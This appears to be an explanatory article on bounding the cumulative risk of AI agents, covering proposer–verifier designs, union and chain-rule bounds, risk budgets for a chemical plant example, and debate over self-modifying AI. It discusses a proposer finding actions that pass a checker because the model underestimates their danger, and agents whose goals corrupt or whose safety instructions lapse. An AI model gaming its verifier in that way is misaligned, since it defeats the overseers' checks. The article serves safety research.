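# Composing probabilistic safety guarantees over long sequences of actions

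## An agent that acts only when a checker accepts the risk

A probabilistic safety guarantee is an upper bound on the probability that a system will cause a specified harm. Engineers use such figures for aircraft and nuclear power plants, and some AI researchers want them for AI agents, which are programs that repeatedly take an action and observe the result, often without a person reviewing each action. Composing guarantees means using bounds on the risk of single actions to calculate a bound on the risk of a whole sequence. This matters because a chance of disaster that is negligible for one action may be intolerable for an agent that acts a million times.

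Most of this work assumes an agent split into two parts. A *proposer*, which may be very capable and need not be trusted, suggests an action and attaches a *certificate*, a checkable argument that the action's risk is at most some number. A small *verifier*, which must be trusted, checks the certificate. If the verifier accepts it, the agent takes the action. Otherwise, the agent switches to a *backup policy* that was certified in advance.

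### Where the design comes from

The split has roots in work on AI systems that rewrite their own code. Such a system has to judge its successor, which should be smarter than it is, before switching it on. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) explains that a parent that could check what its successor would do in every situation would already know all the successor's moves, so the successor would not be smarter in any useful sense. The parent therefore has to reason about the successor abstractly. The paper calls this *Vingean reflection*, after Vernor Vinge, who had stressed how hard it is for people to predict the behaviour of anything smarter than they are.

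A checker gets around part of the difficulty. The parent can't tell which action its successor will choose, but it can inspect the successor's code and establish that the successor will take a default action unless it has a valid proof for another one. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, call this a "suggester-verifier architecture". After an observation, the suggester (called the proposer here) returns either an error or an action with a formal proof that the action's expected utility is at least as high as the default's. The agent checks the proof, takes the action if the proof is valid, and takes the default otherwise. Fallenstein and Soares suggest starting with "do nothing" as the default, since it is unlikely to destroy the world.

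*Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning* (Kumar and Fallenstein, 2017) gives the agent's logic in three lines of pseudocode. Kumar and Fallenstein tried to implement the design in Botworld, a grid world whose robots can inspect, construct and reprogram one another. They estimated that a self-improving agent there would take about four person-years to build, in addition to the more than 25 person-years that went into the software it depended on.

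Even in this early form, the design had trouble with long sequences. To approve a successor of its own kind, an agent has to believe that whatever the successor proves is true. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a sufficiently strong, consistent proof system cannot prove its own consistency, so the agent cannot justify this belief about a successor that uses the same system. One workaround is a series of progressively weaker proof systems, each strong enough to justify trust in the next. An agent that starts with seven weaker systems below its own can rewrite itself only seven times, because each successor must use a weaker system than the last.

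Simply letting the agent trust its successors' proofs is worse. Fallenstein and Soares describe an agent whose only goal is that a button goes down, no matter when. It reasons that waiting is fine, because at the next step it will either press the button or have found an argument that the button will go down anyway. It reasons the same way at every later step and never presses the button, even though each decision had a justification that was acceptable under its own rules.

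That story doesn't involve probability, and the theorem that the suggester has to prove compares two actions rather than stating a risk. If the default action is dangerous, an equally dangerous alternative can pass. So can an action that is somewhat more dangerous than the default but much more profitable, depending on how the utility function weighs danger against profit. Keeping the chance of disaster below a fixed figure requires a certificate that includes that figure.

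### World model, safety specification, verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a safety-critical AI system should come with a quantitative guarantee produced by three components.

The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect the world. For each state and action, it gives the probabilities of what happens next and of what the system will observe. Where the modellers can't settle on one set of probabilities, as with human behaviour, the model may include a range of them, and the guarantee must then hold for all of them. The *safety specification* assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of a policy and a world model, which here is the probability of disaster. The *verifier* is an algorithm that computes or bounds this number, and the system qualifies if the result falls in a range that people have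 agreed to permit.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from Level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, through ad hoc testing and automated attempts to break the system, up to Level 10. A Level 9 verifier produces a *sound* bound, meaning that the true probability of failure, relative to the world model, never exceeds it. Level 10 also requires that a person can follow the proof. The certificates discussed here are Level 9. A person need not understand them, because checking a proof is far easier than finding one, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that a few hundred lines of human-written code can do the checking. This also makes it reasonable to leave the proposer untrusted, since a correct checker will reject a bad proof however cunning the proposer is.

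Dalrymple and colleagues make two further suggestions that matter for long runs. The first is the backup system, which is needed because switching an AI off is not always safe. They give the example of an AI controlling a moving car. The second is to deploy a system for a limited period, after which it shuts down or enters a safe mode unless a fresh verification succeeds.

Versions of this idea now appear in proposals for ordinary software agents. Meijer's *Return of the Theorem* (2026) cites agents that have leaked data and made unauthorized purchases, and argues that an agent should be able to act only after a formal check has shown the action to be safe. Meijer's checks compare an agent's plan with a company's business rules, which a plan either obeys or breaks. This works for a rule about who may approve a refund, but less well for machinery in which every available action, including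 doing nothing, carries some risk.

### A chemical plant

Suppose an agent operates the valves of a chemical plant, where badly chosen settings can cause an explosion. It takes 1,000 actions a day for a year, or 365,000 in total. The owners will accept at most a 1% probability of an explosion during the year.

In one round, the sensors send in temperatures and pressures, and the proposer suggests opening a coolant valve a little further and attaches a certificate. If the verifier accepts the certificate, the valve moves. Otherwise the backup policy takes over, perhaps by cutting the feed and cooling the reactor in a fixed order. Doing nothing would be a poor backup here, since some reactions keep producing heat even if no one touches a valve.

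The terms needed to talk about the plant, with their formulas, are these:

- *Failure* is the irreversible event that the guarantee is meant to prevent, here the explosion. Let τ be the number of the step at which it happens, with τ = ∞ if it never does. After a failure the run counts as failed for good.
- A *step* is one action by the agent and the observation that follows it. Step t is the pair (a_t, o_t).
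- The *history* before step t is everything the agent has done and seen so far: H_t = (o_0, a_1, o_1, …), ending with the observation that closed step t − 1. The first entry, o_0, is the sensor reading at the start.
- A *policy* π is a rule that gives an action for every possible history: a_t = π(H_t). Dalrymple and colleagues also let the rule pick at random among several actions. Proposer, verifier and backup taken together amount to a policy, even if nobody could write it down.
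- The *horizon* T is the number of steps over which the guarantee is meant to hold. For the plant, T = 365,000.
- The *per-step risk* is the probability of failure at step t, given the history so far and no earlier failure: h_t = P(τ = t | H_t, τ ≥ t).
- The *cumulative risk* is the probability of failure at any step up to the horizon: R_T = P(τ ≤ T). The owners' demand is that R_T ≤ 0.01.

The per-step risk at the plant varies with the history. It might be one in ten billion on a quiet night and one in a hundred thousand just after a pump has stalled. Nobody knows at the start of the year which values it will take.

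With these terms, the content of a per-action certificate is easy to write down. Under model M, given this history, action a leads to failure with probability at most δ:

P_M(τ = t | H_t, τ ≥ t, a_t = a) ≤ δ

The statement covers only one action after one particular history, so different sensor readings require a new certificate. It also covers only failure at step t. If a valve setting chosen today bursts a pipe tomorrow, the explosion counts as a failure at one of tomorrow's steps. The subscript M means that the probability is the one in the model, which may differ from the probability in the plant.

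### The risk in the model and the chance that the model is wrong

A certificate gives a bound, δ, on the risk of failure if the world model is right. It generally includes nothing about ε, the chance that the model is wrong in a way that makes the bound invalid. People often confuse these two numbers.

Suppose the verifier accepts an action with δ equal to one in a billion, and suppose the plant's engineers think there is one chance in a thousand that the model leaves out something important, such as a corroded valve seat. If the model is right, the risk is at most δ. If it is wrong, the certificate gives no bound, and the risk could be anything up to 1. Putting the cases together,

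probability of failure at this step ≤ (1 − ε) · δ + ε

which comes to about one in a thousand. Practically all of it is ε. The figure is a ceiling, and a pessimistic one, because a plant with a corroded valve seat doesn't explode every time somebody touches a valve. But the certificate offers no grounds for a lower one, and a better proof that brought δ down to one in a trillion would leave the ceiling where it was.

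Formal proof does not remove the problem. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) argues that agents that act on logical proofs still have to assume prior probabilities for their environment, so what they prove about the environment is no more reliable than a statistical calculation. The proof guarantees the bound only if the assumptions hold, which the proof can't establish.

Bounds that come from data have a similar second number, a confidence level, and are incomplete without it. An engineer who has tested a valve many times might report with 95% confidence that its failure rate is at most one in 10,000. The remaining 5% describes how often the method can err, not the probability of an explosion. If the method were used repeatedly on fresh data, it would produce a bound below the true rate in up to 5% of cases.

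Dalrymple and colleagues recognize this problem and want the verification itself to account for uncertainty about the model. They also want monitors that check for signs of a bad model while the system runs. They respond to the objection that the world is too complicated to model well enough. Every approach to AI safety rests on assumptions about the world, they argue, and a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit so that others can challenge them. That is a good reason to prefer explicit models, but it doesn't make ε small for any particular model.

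There is also reason to expect ε to be larger with a strong proposer than with a weak one. Soares and Fallenstein describe a 2002 experiment by Bird and Layzell in which a genetic algorithm, given the task of making an oscillator, turned the tracks on the circuit board into a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. A simulation containing only the features that seemed relevant would never have produced that solution. A proposer that searches millions of valve settings for ones that pass the check is in a similar position. Some settings pass because they are safe and others because the model underestimates their danger, and a wider search will find more of both. An engineer who tested the model on ordinary valve settings may therefore have learned little about its accuracy on the settings the proposer finds.

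By the end of the year the verifier may have accepted as many as 365,000 certificates, each concerning one action, after one history, under a model. The owners' 1% limit applies to the risk of an explosion at any time in the year, in the actual plant. The crudest way to get from the certificates to a bound for the whole year is the union bound, which adds up the risks of the separate steps. Before relying on it, the owners would need to know how small each δ must be for that sum to stay below 1%, and what else must be true of the model and of later actions.

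## Adding up the failure risk of many steps

The *union bound*, which engineers often call Boole's inequality, is the rule that the probability of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their separate probabilities. For two events A and B,

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) ≤ P(A) + P(B)

because adding the two probabilities counts the cases in which both happen twice. Bringing in more events one at a time extends the inequality to any number of them.

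For an irreversible failure the derivation is slightly different. A run can fail only once, so failing at step 1 and failing at step 2 are mutually exclusive, and the probabilities for the separate steps add up exactly:

R_T = P(τ = 1) + P(τ = 2) + … + P(τ = T)

To fail at step t, a run has to reach step t without failing and then fail there. Suppose the certificates keep the per-step risk h_t at or below some number c_t on every history without a failure. Then

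P(τ = t) ≤ c_t · P(τ ≥ t) ≤ c_t

and so R_T ≤ c_1 + c_2 + … + c_T. The last inequality rounds P(τ ≥ t), the chance that the run is still going at step t, up to 1. When the total risk is small, nearly every run is still going and the rounding costs almost nothing.

Suppose each of the chemical plant's 365,000 certificates for the year limits the risk of an explosion to one in a million. Adding these limits gives a union bound of 36.5% on the risk of an explosion during the year, but the owners wanted 1%. To meet their limit with equal bounds, each certificate would have to limit the risk to 0.01 / 365,000, or about one in 36.5 million.

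This argument doesn't require the steps to be independent. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) proves a version for language models that solve a problem in a series of reasoning steps. At each step, the model proposes several candidates and a selector picks one. If the chance of a bad pick is at most ε at every state the model reaches, the chance of failure over at most L steps is at most Lε. The candidates and the error rate at each step can depend in any way on earlier steps.

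*AI Harness* (2026) applies the same sum to agents built on large general-purpose models, where the event to avoid at each step is the breakdown of an assumption behind the safety proof. If the sum exceeds 1, the bound is vacuous, since every probability is at most 1. The paper also requires each term to be a bound that somebody can justify, so a failure frequency copied from one experiment doesn't qualify. The sum doesn't include failure modes that the specification leaves out, such as the plant's corroded valve seat.

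### Multiplying the chances of survival

The rounding in the union bound is avoidable. By the chain rule of probability, the chance of getting through all T steps is the chance of surviving step 1, times the chance of surviving step 2 given survival of step 1, and so on. If the per-step risk never exceeds c_t on any safe history, each factor is at least 1 − c_t, and

P(τ > T) ≥ (1 − c_1)(1 − c_2) … (1 − c_T)

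This formula holds even when the steps are dependent, although it looks like the one for independent events, because each factor is already conditional on everything before it. A stalled pump at step 500 may make an explosion at step 501 much more likely, and the formula still holds as long as c_501 is high enough to cover the case of a stalled pump.

For the plant with one-in-a-million certificates, the chance of surviving the year is at least 0.999999 to the power 365,000, or 69.4%. The cumulative risk is therefore at most about 31%, compared with 36.5% from the union bound. The two bounds hardly differ at low risk and separate as the sum grows:

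| Limit on each of 365,000 steps | Union bound | Chain-rule bound |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7 × 10⁻⁸ | 1% | 0.995% |
| 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 10% | 9.5% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 36.5% | 30.6% |
| 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 100% | 63.2% |
| 8.2 × 10⁻⁶ | vacuous | 95.0% |

The chain-rule bound never becomes vacuous, but a guarantee that a plant has at most a 95% chance of exploding is of little use to its owners. When the risk is low enough that anyone would want to run the plant, the simple sum is good enough.

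Both bounds require the limit on each step's risk to hold "on any safe history". An engineer might instead give the average risk at step t over all the histories the plant could have had by then. The chain rule works with that average too, but the average depends on how often the plant gets into risky states, which depends on what the agent does. If the proposer stalls pumps more often than the engineer expected, the average is wrong, while a limit that holds after every safe history is still valid.

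*PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions* (2026) applies the chain rule to control systems whose disturbances are known only from samples. The paper first proves that, from every state in a safe set, the system stays in the set for one more step with probability at least 1 − ε. By the chain rule, it stays there for k steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^k. The one-step bound comes from data and could be wrong, so it holds with confidence 1 − δ. The δ is counted only once, regardless of the number of steps, because a single set of samples supports the bound for all states and steps.

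### The same risk at every step, and very different totals

People often have less to go on than a limit for every safe history. They may have only a *marginal* probability for each step, meaning the probability of trouble at that step taken by itself, whatever happens at the others. Let A_t be the event that conditions at step t would set off an explosion, whether or not the plant is still standing by then. The marginal probabilities P(A_t) confine the total to a range that the mathematician Maurice Fréchet worked out in 1935:

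largest P(A_t) ≤ P(at least one A_t) ≤ the smaller of 1 and the sum of all P(A_t)

The range can be enormous, for example over a million steps (a little under three years at the plant) that each have a marginal failure probability of one in a million.

- Suppose the only danger is a manufacturing flaw in the reactor, which has a one-in-a-million chance of being there and would make any step set off an explosion. A flawed reactor explodes at the first step and a sound one never does. The cumulative risk is one in a million.
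- Suppose the danger comes from random surges, with a fresh and independent one-in-a-million chance at each step. The cumulative risk is 1 − 0.999999^1,000,000, or about 63%.
- Suppose exactly one of the next million batches of feed contains an explosive contaminant, each batch is equally likely to be the bad one, and each step uses one batch. The cumulative risk is 100%.

An engineer who tested any single step, however many times, would measure a failure rate of one in a million at all three plants. The plants differ only in how often failures at different steps occur in the same run, and the failure rates of individual steps don't show this. To tell the plants apart, the engineer would need data on whole runs or an argument about what causes the failures.

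The certificates described earlier are more informative because each one bounds the risk given the history and no earlier failure. At the plant with the contaminated batch, each safe step makes the next batch more likely to be the contaminated one. Halfway through, the per-step risk has doubled to one in 500,000, and at the last step it is 1. A limit of one in a million is false from step 2, where the risk is one in 999,999, so a correct verifier would refuse the certificate. Because the certificates rule out this case, the chain-rule bound for a million of them is 63% rather than 100%.

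At the plant with the possible flaw, the certificates would be valid but loose. Once the reactor survives the first step, we know it is sound, so the risk from then on is zero. If the certificates still put the risk of each later step at one in a million, their sum is a million times the true cumulative risk.

Ono, Williams and Blackmore (2014), in *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk*, work out how much the union bound overstates the total risk. If N failures exclude one another, the bound is exact. If they are all the same event, it overstates the total by a factor of N. If they are independent, the overstatement is of the order of the square of the total, so a limit of 1% corresponds to a true risk only slightly below 1%. They expect the bound to be close to exact in most planning problems, because a vehicle that hits an obstacle at one moment doesn't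 usually hit others at other moments.

Lew, Bonalli and Pavone (2023), in *Risk-Averse Trajectory Optimization via Sample Average Approximation*, point out that limiting the risk at each moment does not by itself put the same limit on the whole trip, and that fixing this with Boole's inequality makes the answer depend on how finely the planner divides time. For example, a drone that is off course because its load is heavier than expected will be off course by nearly the same amount a hundredth of a second later. Checking ten times as often then adds ten times as many terms for much the same danger. The planner has to make each term smaller, and with fine enough time steps it may find no acceptable path. Lew and colleagues instead simulate whole trajectories and look at the worst moment of each one, which counts a single mishap once.

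A certificate for the *first* failure should in principle avoid this double counting. Given that the drone was clear of the wall a hundredth of a second ago, the chance that it hits the wall now is tiny. But the proposer has to prove that the chance is tiny, which requires tracking what past safety implies about the load. If it can prove only the cruder marginal figure, the double counting returns.

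### Three layers of checks on a care robot

The same arithmetic applies to several checks on one task. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a care-home robot that acts on plans from a large language model. A caregiver asks it to visit three rooms, check on the residents, bring water if needed and leave people alone during rest periods.

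The proposal has three layers because the information needed for the safety checks arrives at three different times. Before the robot collects any sensor data, the user layer checks the plan against the request, the rules and ethical limits such as keeping cameras out of bathrooms. Once sensor data is available, the operational layer checks whether the robot has authority to act in its current surroundings, since a room may be closed for a clinical procedure, for instance. While the robot moves, the functional layer prevents collisions and limits the force of its arm. The task is safe only if all three layers work.

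Bensalem and colleagues assign the three layers illustrative success probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92, loosely based on published results for similar components. The failure probabilities of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.08 sum to 0.23, so the task is safe with probability at least 0.77. This is the best lower bound that can be derived from these three numbers alone. The Fréchet upper bound is 0.90, the success probability of the weakest layer. If the layers were independent, the probability of success would be the product of the three, 0.787.

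The chain rule allows a higher probability of success if the earlier layers make the later layers' tasks easier. For example, a user layer that rejects plans to enter rooms during rest periods also removes some of the hard cases for the operational layer. Bensalem and colleagues suppose that the operational layer succeeds with probability 0.94 on plans that passed the user layer, and the functional layer with probability 0.96 on plans that passed both. The product is 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96, or 0.857. They stress that such filtering might not help in a real deployment. Its effect would have to be measured, and standard statistical methods don't fit the data well because each step of a language-model agent depends on earlier steps.

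The paper presents one of its formulas as another lower bound, but the formula gives an upper bound, so it can overstate safety. It starts from the floor of 0.77 and adds back the probability that each pair of layers fails together, set at 0.02 per pair, to reach 0.830. This overcorrects for the cases in which all three layers fail at once. With the paper's figure of 0.004 for a triple failure, the exact answer is 0.826. (This differs from the 0.857 above because the illustrative inputs aren't consistent with one another.) The error is small here, but it grows with the chance of a triple failure, which is a concern when all the layers rely on the same language model.

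The example also shows that strong layers can't fully make up for a weak one. If bad sensors lower the operational layer's figure from 0.90 to 0.75, the floor drops from 0.77 to 0.62. Raising both of the other layers to 0.99 brings it back only to 0.73.

These layers check different things, so every one of them has to succeed. The total failure rate is therefore lower when their failures fall on the same tasks than when they are spread over separate tasks. The opposite is true of backups, where two checkers look for the same danger and only one has to catch it. If each misses one dangerous action in a thousand, independent checkers would both miss only one in a million, but checkers with the same blind spot could both miss one in a thousand.

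Even the more optimistic 0.857 covers only one task. If it applied to every task regardless of what had happened before, the robot would have about a 21% chance of completing ten tasks safely.

### Dividing a risk budget

The owners can also use the union bound to set a limit on each step's risk. They choose the cumulative risk they will accept, their *risk budget*, and divide it among the steps. Any division keeps the cumulative risk within the budget, as long as the shares add up to no more than the budget and each step's risk stays within its share.

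Equal shares are the simplest choice. *CENTRY* (2026), a framework for estimating and regulating AI risk, divides a total budget of δ equally among three kinds of risk at each of T steps, so each share is δ / (3T). *CENTRY* describes this as easy to implement but not necessarily efficient. It also requires a very accurate forecaster, because the predicted risk has to stay below the share by a margin that covers the forecaster's error. With a 1% budget and the plant's 365,000 steps, each share is about nine in a billion, and a forecaster whose error might be larger than that could never approve anything.

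Such small shares are attainable only if a step's risk falls fast enough with effort. Under the assumptions of Sunkaraneni and colleagues, it falls exponentially with the number of candidates drawn and selector votes taken, so a run a thousand times longer needs only a roughly fixed number of extra repetitions per step. But this relies on repeated calls making independent errors. If the model never proposes a good candidate at some step, drawing more candidates doesn't help.

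Safety margins behave similarly. Ono and colleagues plan paths for vehicles subject to Gaussian disturbances and measure the required distance from a wall in standard deviations. A risk of 1% requires about 2.3 standard deviations, and a risk of 2.7 × 10⁻⁸ requires about 5.4. Dividing the risk budget by 365,000 therefore only slightly more than doubles the margin, if the disturbances are still Gaussian at 5.4 standard deviations. That assumption is hard to check, because it would take tens of millions of trials to see even one event that far out.

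#### Spending risk where it is worth most

Ono and colleagues use the example of a racing car to show why equal shares of risk can be a poor choice. The car has to reach the finish quickly, with at most a 0.1% chance of hitting a wall. A driver who keeps the same distance from the wall everywhere takes the corner wide and loses time. A better driver cuts close at the corner, where taking more risk shortens the path, and stays well clear of the wall on the straight, where it would not. This driver finishes sooner with the same total risk. Their planner optimizes the shares along with the path.

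Marques Barbosa and Löfberg (2026), in *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection*, divide the risk among steps while the system is running. Their controller plans a fixed number of steps ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again. Each time, it jointly chooses the risk shares, the control inputs and, from a list prepared in advance, a rule for reacting to disturbances. They argue that shares fixed beforehand are often too cautious, because the best division changes as the system moves. However, the risk limit applies to each plan separately, so with a 1% limit per plan, the risk over the whole run can exceed 1%.

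A verifier could instead keep one account for the year. Each time it accepts a certificate with bound δ_t, it deducts δ_t from what is left of the 1%, and it refuses any proposal that would overdraw the account. The proposer can then spend more after a pump has stalled and less on a quiet night, without anyone having fixed the shares in advance. The union bound still holds, because

R_T ≤ E[the sum of δ_t over the steps that the run reaches]

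and the verifier keeps that sum at or below 1% in every possible run. The account has to cover the backup policy too. If the agent uses up its budget in October, the backup has to operate the plant or shut it down safely, and neither is free of risk. The verifier would therefore have to set aside enough for the backup from the start.

#### Turning a limit on the run into a cost per step

Training methods for robots often use costs that add up over time, so a limit on the probability of any failure has to be translated into that form. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) does this for a walking humanoid and a small drone. For a run with T + 1 recorded states and a failure limit of δ, each unsafe state adds 1 − δ/(T + 1) to the total cost and each safe state subtracts δ/(T + 1). If the expected total cost is zero or less, the expected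 number of unsafe states is at most δ. By the union bound, the probability of visiting any unsafe state is then also at most δ.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Suppose a robot that falls over usually stays down for 100 steps. Each fall then adds 100 unsafe states to the count, so a limit meant to allow falls in 1% of runs allows them in only 0.01%. Counting only the first unsafe state in each run would remove the discrepancy.

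Mestres and colleagues found that training went better when later costs counted for less, a standard practice called discounting. Discounting weakens the guarantee, and they give a formula for how much. Their humanoid takes 500 actions in a ten-second episode. If each step's cost counted 1% less than the previous step's, a 1% limit on failure would become a limit of about 30% under the formula, because a fall near the end would hardly count. They acknowledge that their experiments don't meet all the assumptions of their theorems.

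Training also adds to the risk that the guarantee fails. Each time the method updates the robot's policy, it estimates the danger from a new batch of trial runs, and that estimate may be misleading. If this happens with probability at most δ̄ per update, the guarantee for K updates holds with confidence 1 − Kδ̄. The confidence falls linearly with K because each update relies on new data rather than one fixed set of samples.

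Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, derives a similar straight line for simulated driving. The method forecasts conditions such as the density of traffic and then plans n steps ahead. With probability at most α the true conditions lie outside the forecast range, and at each step there is a further chance of at most q that the car comes closer to another vehicle than predicted. A block of n steps therefore goes wrong with probability at most α + nq, and T steps with probability at most

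⌈T/n⌉ · (α + nq)

where ⌈T/n⌉ is the number of blocks, rounded up. With α at 1%, q at 0.1% and blocks of ten steps, the limit per block is 2%, and after 50 blocks, or 500 steps, the bound reaches 100%. Part of this is waste. Tomashevskiy assumes that conditions stay the same throughout a driving episode, so a bad forecast is a single event that affects every block in the episode. Charging α once per episode would be enough, and would bring the bound for 500 steps in one episode down to 51%.

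#### Budgets for a run with no fixed end

Equal shares require a horizon. If the plant is to run indefinitely, any fixed share, however small, eventually adds up to more than the budget. The shares have to shrink, and fast enough for their infinite sum to stay finite. A common choice makes the share proportional to 1/t². Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6, a budget of Δ allows step t a risk of

6Δ / (π² t²)

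With Δ at 1%, the first step is allowed a 0.61% chance of failure. Step 1,000 is allowed about six in a billion, and the last step of the first year is allowed less than one in twenty trillion. More than 99.9% of the budget goes to the first day. From step 472 onward, which the plant reaches in under half a day, each step's share is smaller than the 2.7 × 10⁻⁸ it would get if the budget were divided equally over a year.

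The owners can do much better by applying the same formula to years and dividing each year's share equally among its steps. The first year then gets 0.61%, or 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ per step, about 60% of what it would get if the plant closed after a year. The second year gets 4.2 × 10⁻⁹ per step and the tenth 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁰. So an open-ended guarantee requires only modestly stricter certificates at first, but they have to keep getting stricter for as long as the plant runs. If the per-step risk can't be brought below some positive level, the cumulative risk approaches 1, as *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) shows for agents that keep meeting safety-critical decisions.

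## Whether a small risk at every step makes failure certain in the end

An agent that runs indefinitely can keep its total risk below a fixed limit only if its risk per step keeps shrinking. In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used similar arithmetic to argue that an AI that rewrites its own code will almost certainly go wrong unless its design removes the separate chance of error at each rewrite.

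The argument appeared in a comment on *Evaluating the feasibility of SI’s plan*, a January 2013 post that Kaj Sotala co-wrote. The post objected to staking everything on a perfect theory of safe AI. If the perfect theory had only a 10% chance of success, the post preferred a rougher approach with a 40% chance of completion and, once complete, a 40% chance of safety, or 16% overall. Yudkowsky replied that anyone who thought the rough approach through in enough detail would put its chance of disaster near 100%, not 60%. His reasoning runs as follows:

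1. A self-improving AI will modify itself a very large number of times, say a billion.
2. Unless the design prevents it, each modification has its own chance of corrupting the AI's goals, whatever happened at the earlier ones. Yudkowsky calls this chance "conditionally independent".
3. Over a billion modifications, any such chance adds up to near certainty.
4. The design therefore has to avoid a separate chance of failure at each modification. This looks possible because the first modifications take place inside a computer chip, where events are highly predictable.

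The third claim is too strong, because the total risk depends on the risk per modification. If that risk is one in a hundred million, the chance of at least one corruption in a billion modifications is 99.995%. At one in a billion it is 63%, and at one in ten billion it is 9.5%. To keep the total risk to 1%, the designers would need a risk per modification of 0.01 / 10⁹ = 10⁻¹¹, or one in a hundred billion.

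That is still a very high standard. Benja Fallenstein defended the argument with a thought experiment about Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student who doubted it. Suppose a computer runs a copy of Steinhardt's brain, and the copy tries to make itself superintelligent while keeping its values. It makes billions of mostly small changes, judging each by careful human reasoning. Fallenstein expected that the copy would break, end up with very different values, or work out how much confidence each change required and give up on making a billion of them. The only way Fallenstein knew to reach that confidence was formally verified proof.

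Proof keeps the risk from growing with each step because every proof relies on the same axioms. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the June 2013 post in which Yudkowsky presented a draft paper on work with Herreshoff, explains that proofs are as strong as their axioms. If the axioms are true and the checker is correct, a billion theorems are all true. If there is a 0.5% chance that the axioms are false, the chance that any of the billion theorems is false is at most 0.5%, the same limit as for the first theorem alone. The risk can grow if each modification is instead approved by its average score on test problems, because each approval can let in a new mistake.

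Proofs can be wrong too, as Sotala's post pointed out. In the comments, a cryptography researcher recalled a theorem in a major peer-reviewed journal that turned out to be false after a student tried to implement it. A mechanical checker catches faulty reasoning of that kind, but not a false axiom.

The chemical plant is also less predictable than a chip. Even a perfect proof about a coolant valve can only establish that the probability of an explosion is below some number, and those numbers still add up over many actions. Yudkowsky acknowledged that the step from logic to probability was unsolved. In the comments on the June post, he argued that the split between suggester and verifier doesn't carry over to agents that reason with probabilities, because a new observation can overturn a probability, while a proof stays valid when premises are added.

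### When failure is certain

*A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* proves an exact version of the third claim. Suppose that on every history without a failure, the per-step risk h_t is at least e_t, where e_1, e_2, … are numbers fixed in advance. If the sum of these numbers is infinite, the run eventually fails with probability 1.

To see why, start with the chance of surviving step t. A run that has survived the first t − 1 steps fails at step t with probability at least e_t, whatever its history, so

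P(τ > t) ≤ (1 − e_t) · P(τ > t − 1)

Applying this to each of the first n steps in turn, and using the fact that 1 − x is never more than e^(−x), gives

P(τ > n) ≤ (1 − e_1)(1 − e_2) … (1 − e_n) ≤ exp(−(e_1 + e_2 + … + e_n))

As n grows, the sum in the exponent grows without limit, so the right-hand side approaches zero. A run that never fails must survive the first n steps for every n, so its probability is zero.

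The proof does not assume that steps are independent. They may influence one another in any way, as long as the risk never drops below its floor after any safe history. The floor may also shrink, provided it doesn't shrink too fast. A positive risk at every step is not enough to make failure certain. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* gives a counterexample in which the risk is 1/2 at the first step, 1/4 at the second, 1/8 at the third and so on. These risks add up to 1, and multiplying the chances of surviving each step gives a 28.9% chance of never failing. More than half of such runs fail in the first two steps, but a run that gets through the early steps will probably never fail.

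Failure that is certain in the end may also take an extremely long time. Suppose the risk at step t is 0.01/t, so that it starts at 1% and shrinks. The sum of these risks is infinite, so failure is certain. But the sum grows very slowly. The chance of failure within a billion steps is only about 19%, and it takes roughly 10³⁰ steps to reach 50%. At 1,000 steps a day, the plant would need vastly longer than the age of the universe to get there. An owner therefore needs more than the proposition to judge the risk over the next 20 years.

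The claim that failure is certain in the end requires a lower limit above zero on the true risk at each step, whereas a certificate provides an upper limit. If a verifier accepts a billion certificates, each limiting the risk to one in a million, the union bound on the total risk exceeds one and guarantees nothing. But the system won't necessarily fail, because the true risk might be far below what the proposer managed to prove, or even zero.

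*A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* describes one way a floor on the risk could arise. The paper studies language-model agents that forget a safety instruction from much earlier in a conversation. Suppose that, whenever the history exceeds a certain length, the risk of a violation stays above some fixed positive level at each decision where the instruction matters. An agent that keeps facing such decisions with a history that long will eventually violate the instruction. Clearing the history or repeating the instruction could remove the floor. The risk accumulates over safety-critical decisions, which may be far fewer than the messages.

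### Objections to the billion-modifications argument

Several replies to Yudkowsky's argument on LessWrong, the forum where both posts appeared, dispute whether self-modification has such a floor and whether there would be a billion chances to fail.

Jonah Sinick pointed out that the risks might fall from one stage to the next. If the chance of critical failure is 0.01 at first, then 0.001, then 0.0001 and so on, the total is about 1.1%. Another commenter asked what would make the risks fall if they were independent. People or weaker AIs might solve problems for the system between modifications, but the commenter doubted that there would be enough help or time, and thought it absurd that anyone could know either well enough to put numbers on it. Sinick expected stability to grow by default, and compared this to the Chinese economy, which stagnated for a long time before it began to grow reliably.

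The analogy is weak, because an economy can recover from a bad decade, while an AI with corrupted goals may have no reason to restore them. The arithmetic is sound, though, and the risks don't need to fall tenfold each time. Under the 1/t² schedule with a total risk of 1%, the billionth modification can still carry a risk of about 6 × 10⁻²¹. But the objection doesn't explain how the AI would keep lowering the risk. Another commenter suggested that the AI could spend its growing computing power on making each change more secure, but someone would have to build that strategy in. An AI that accepted a risk of 10⁻¹⁰ per change to save computing power would never reduce it further.

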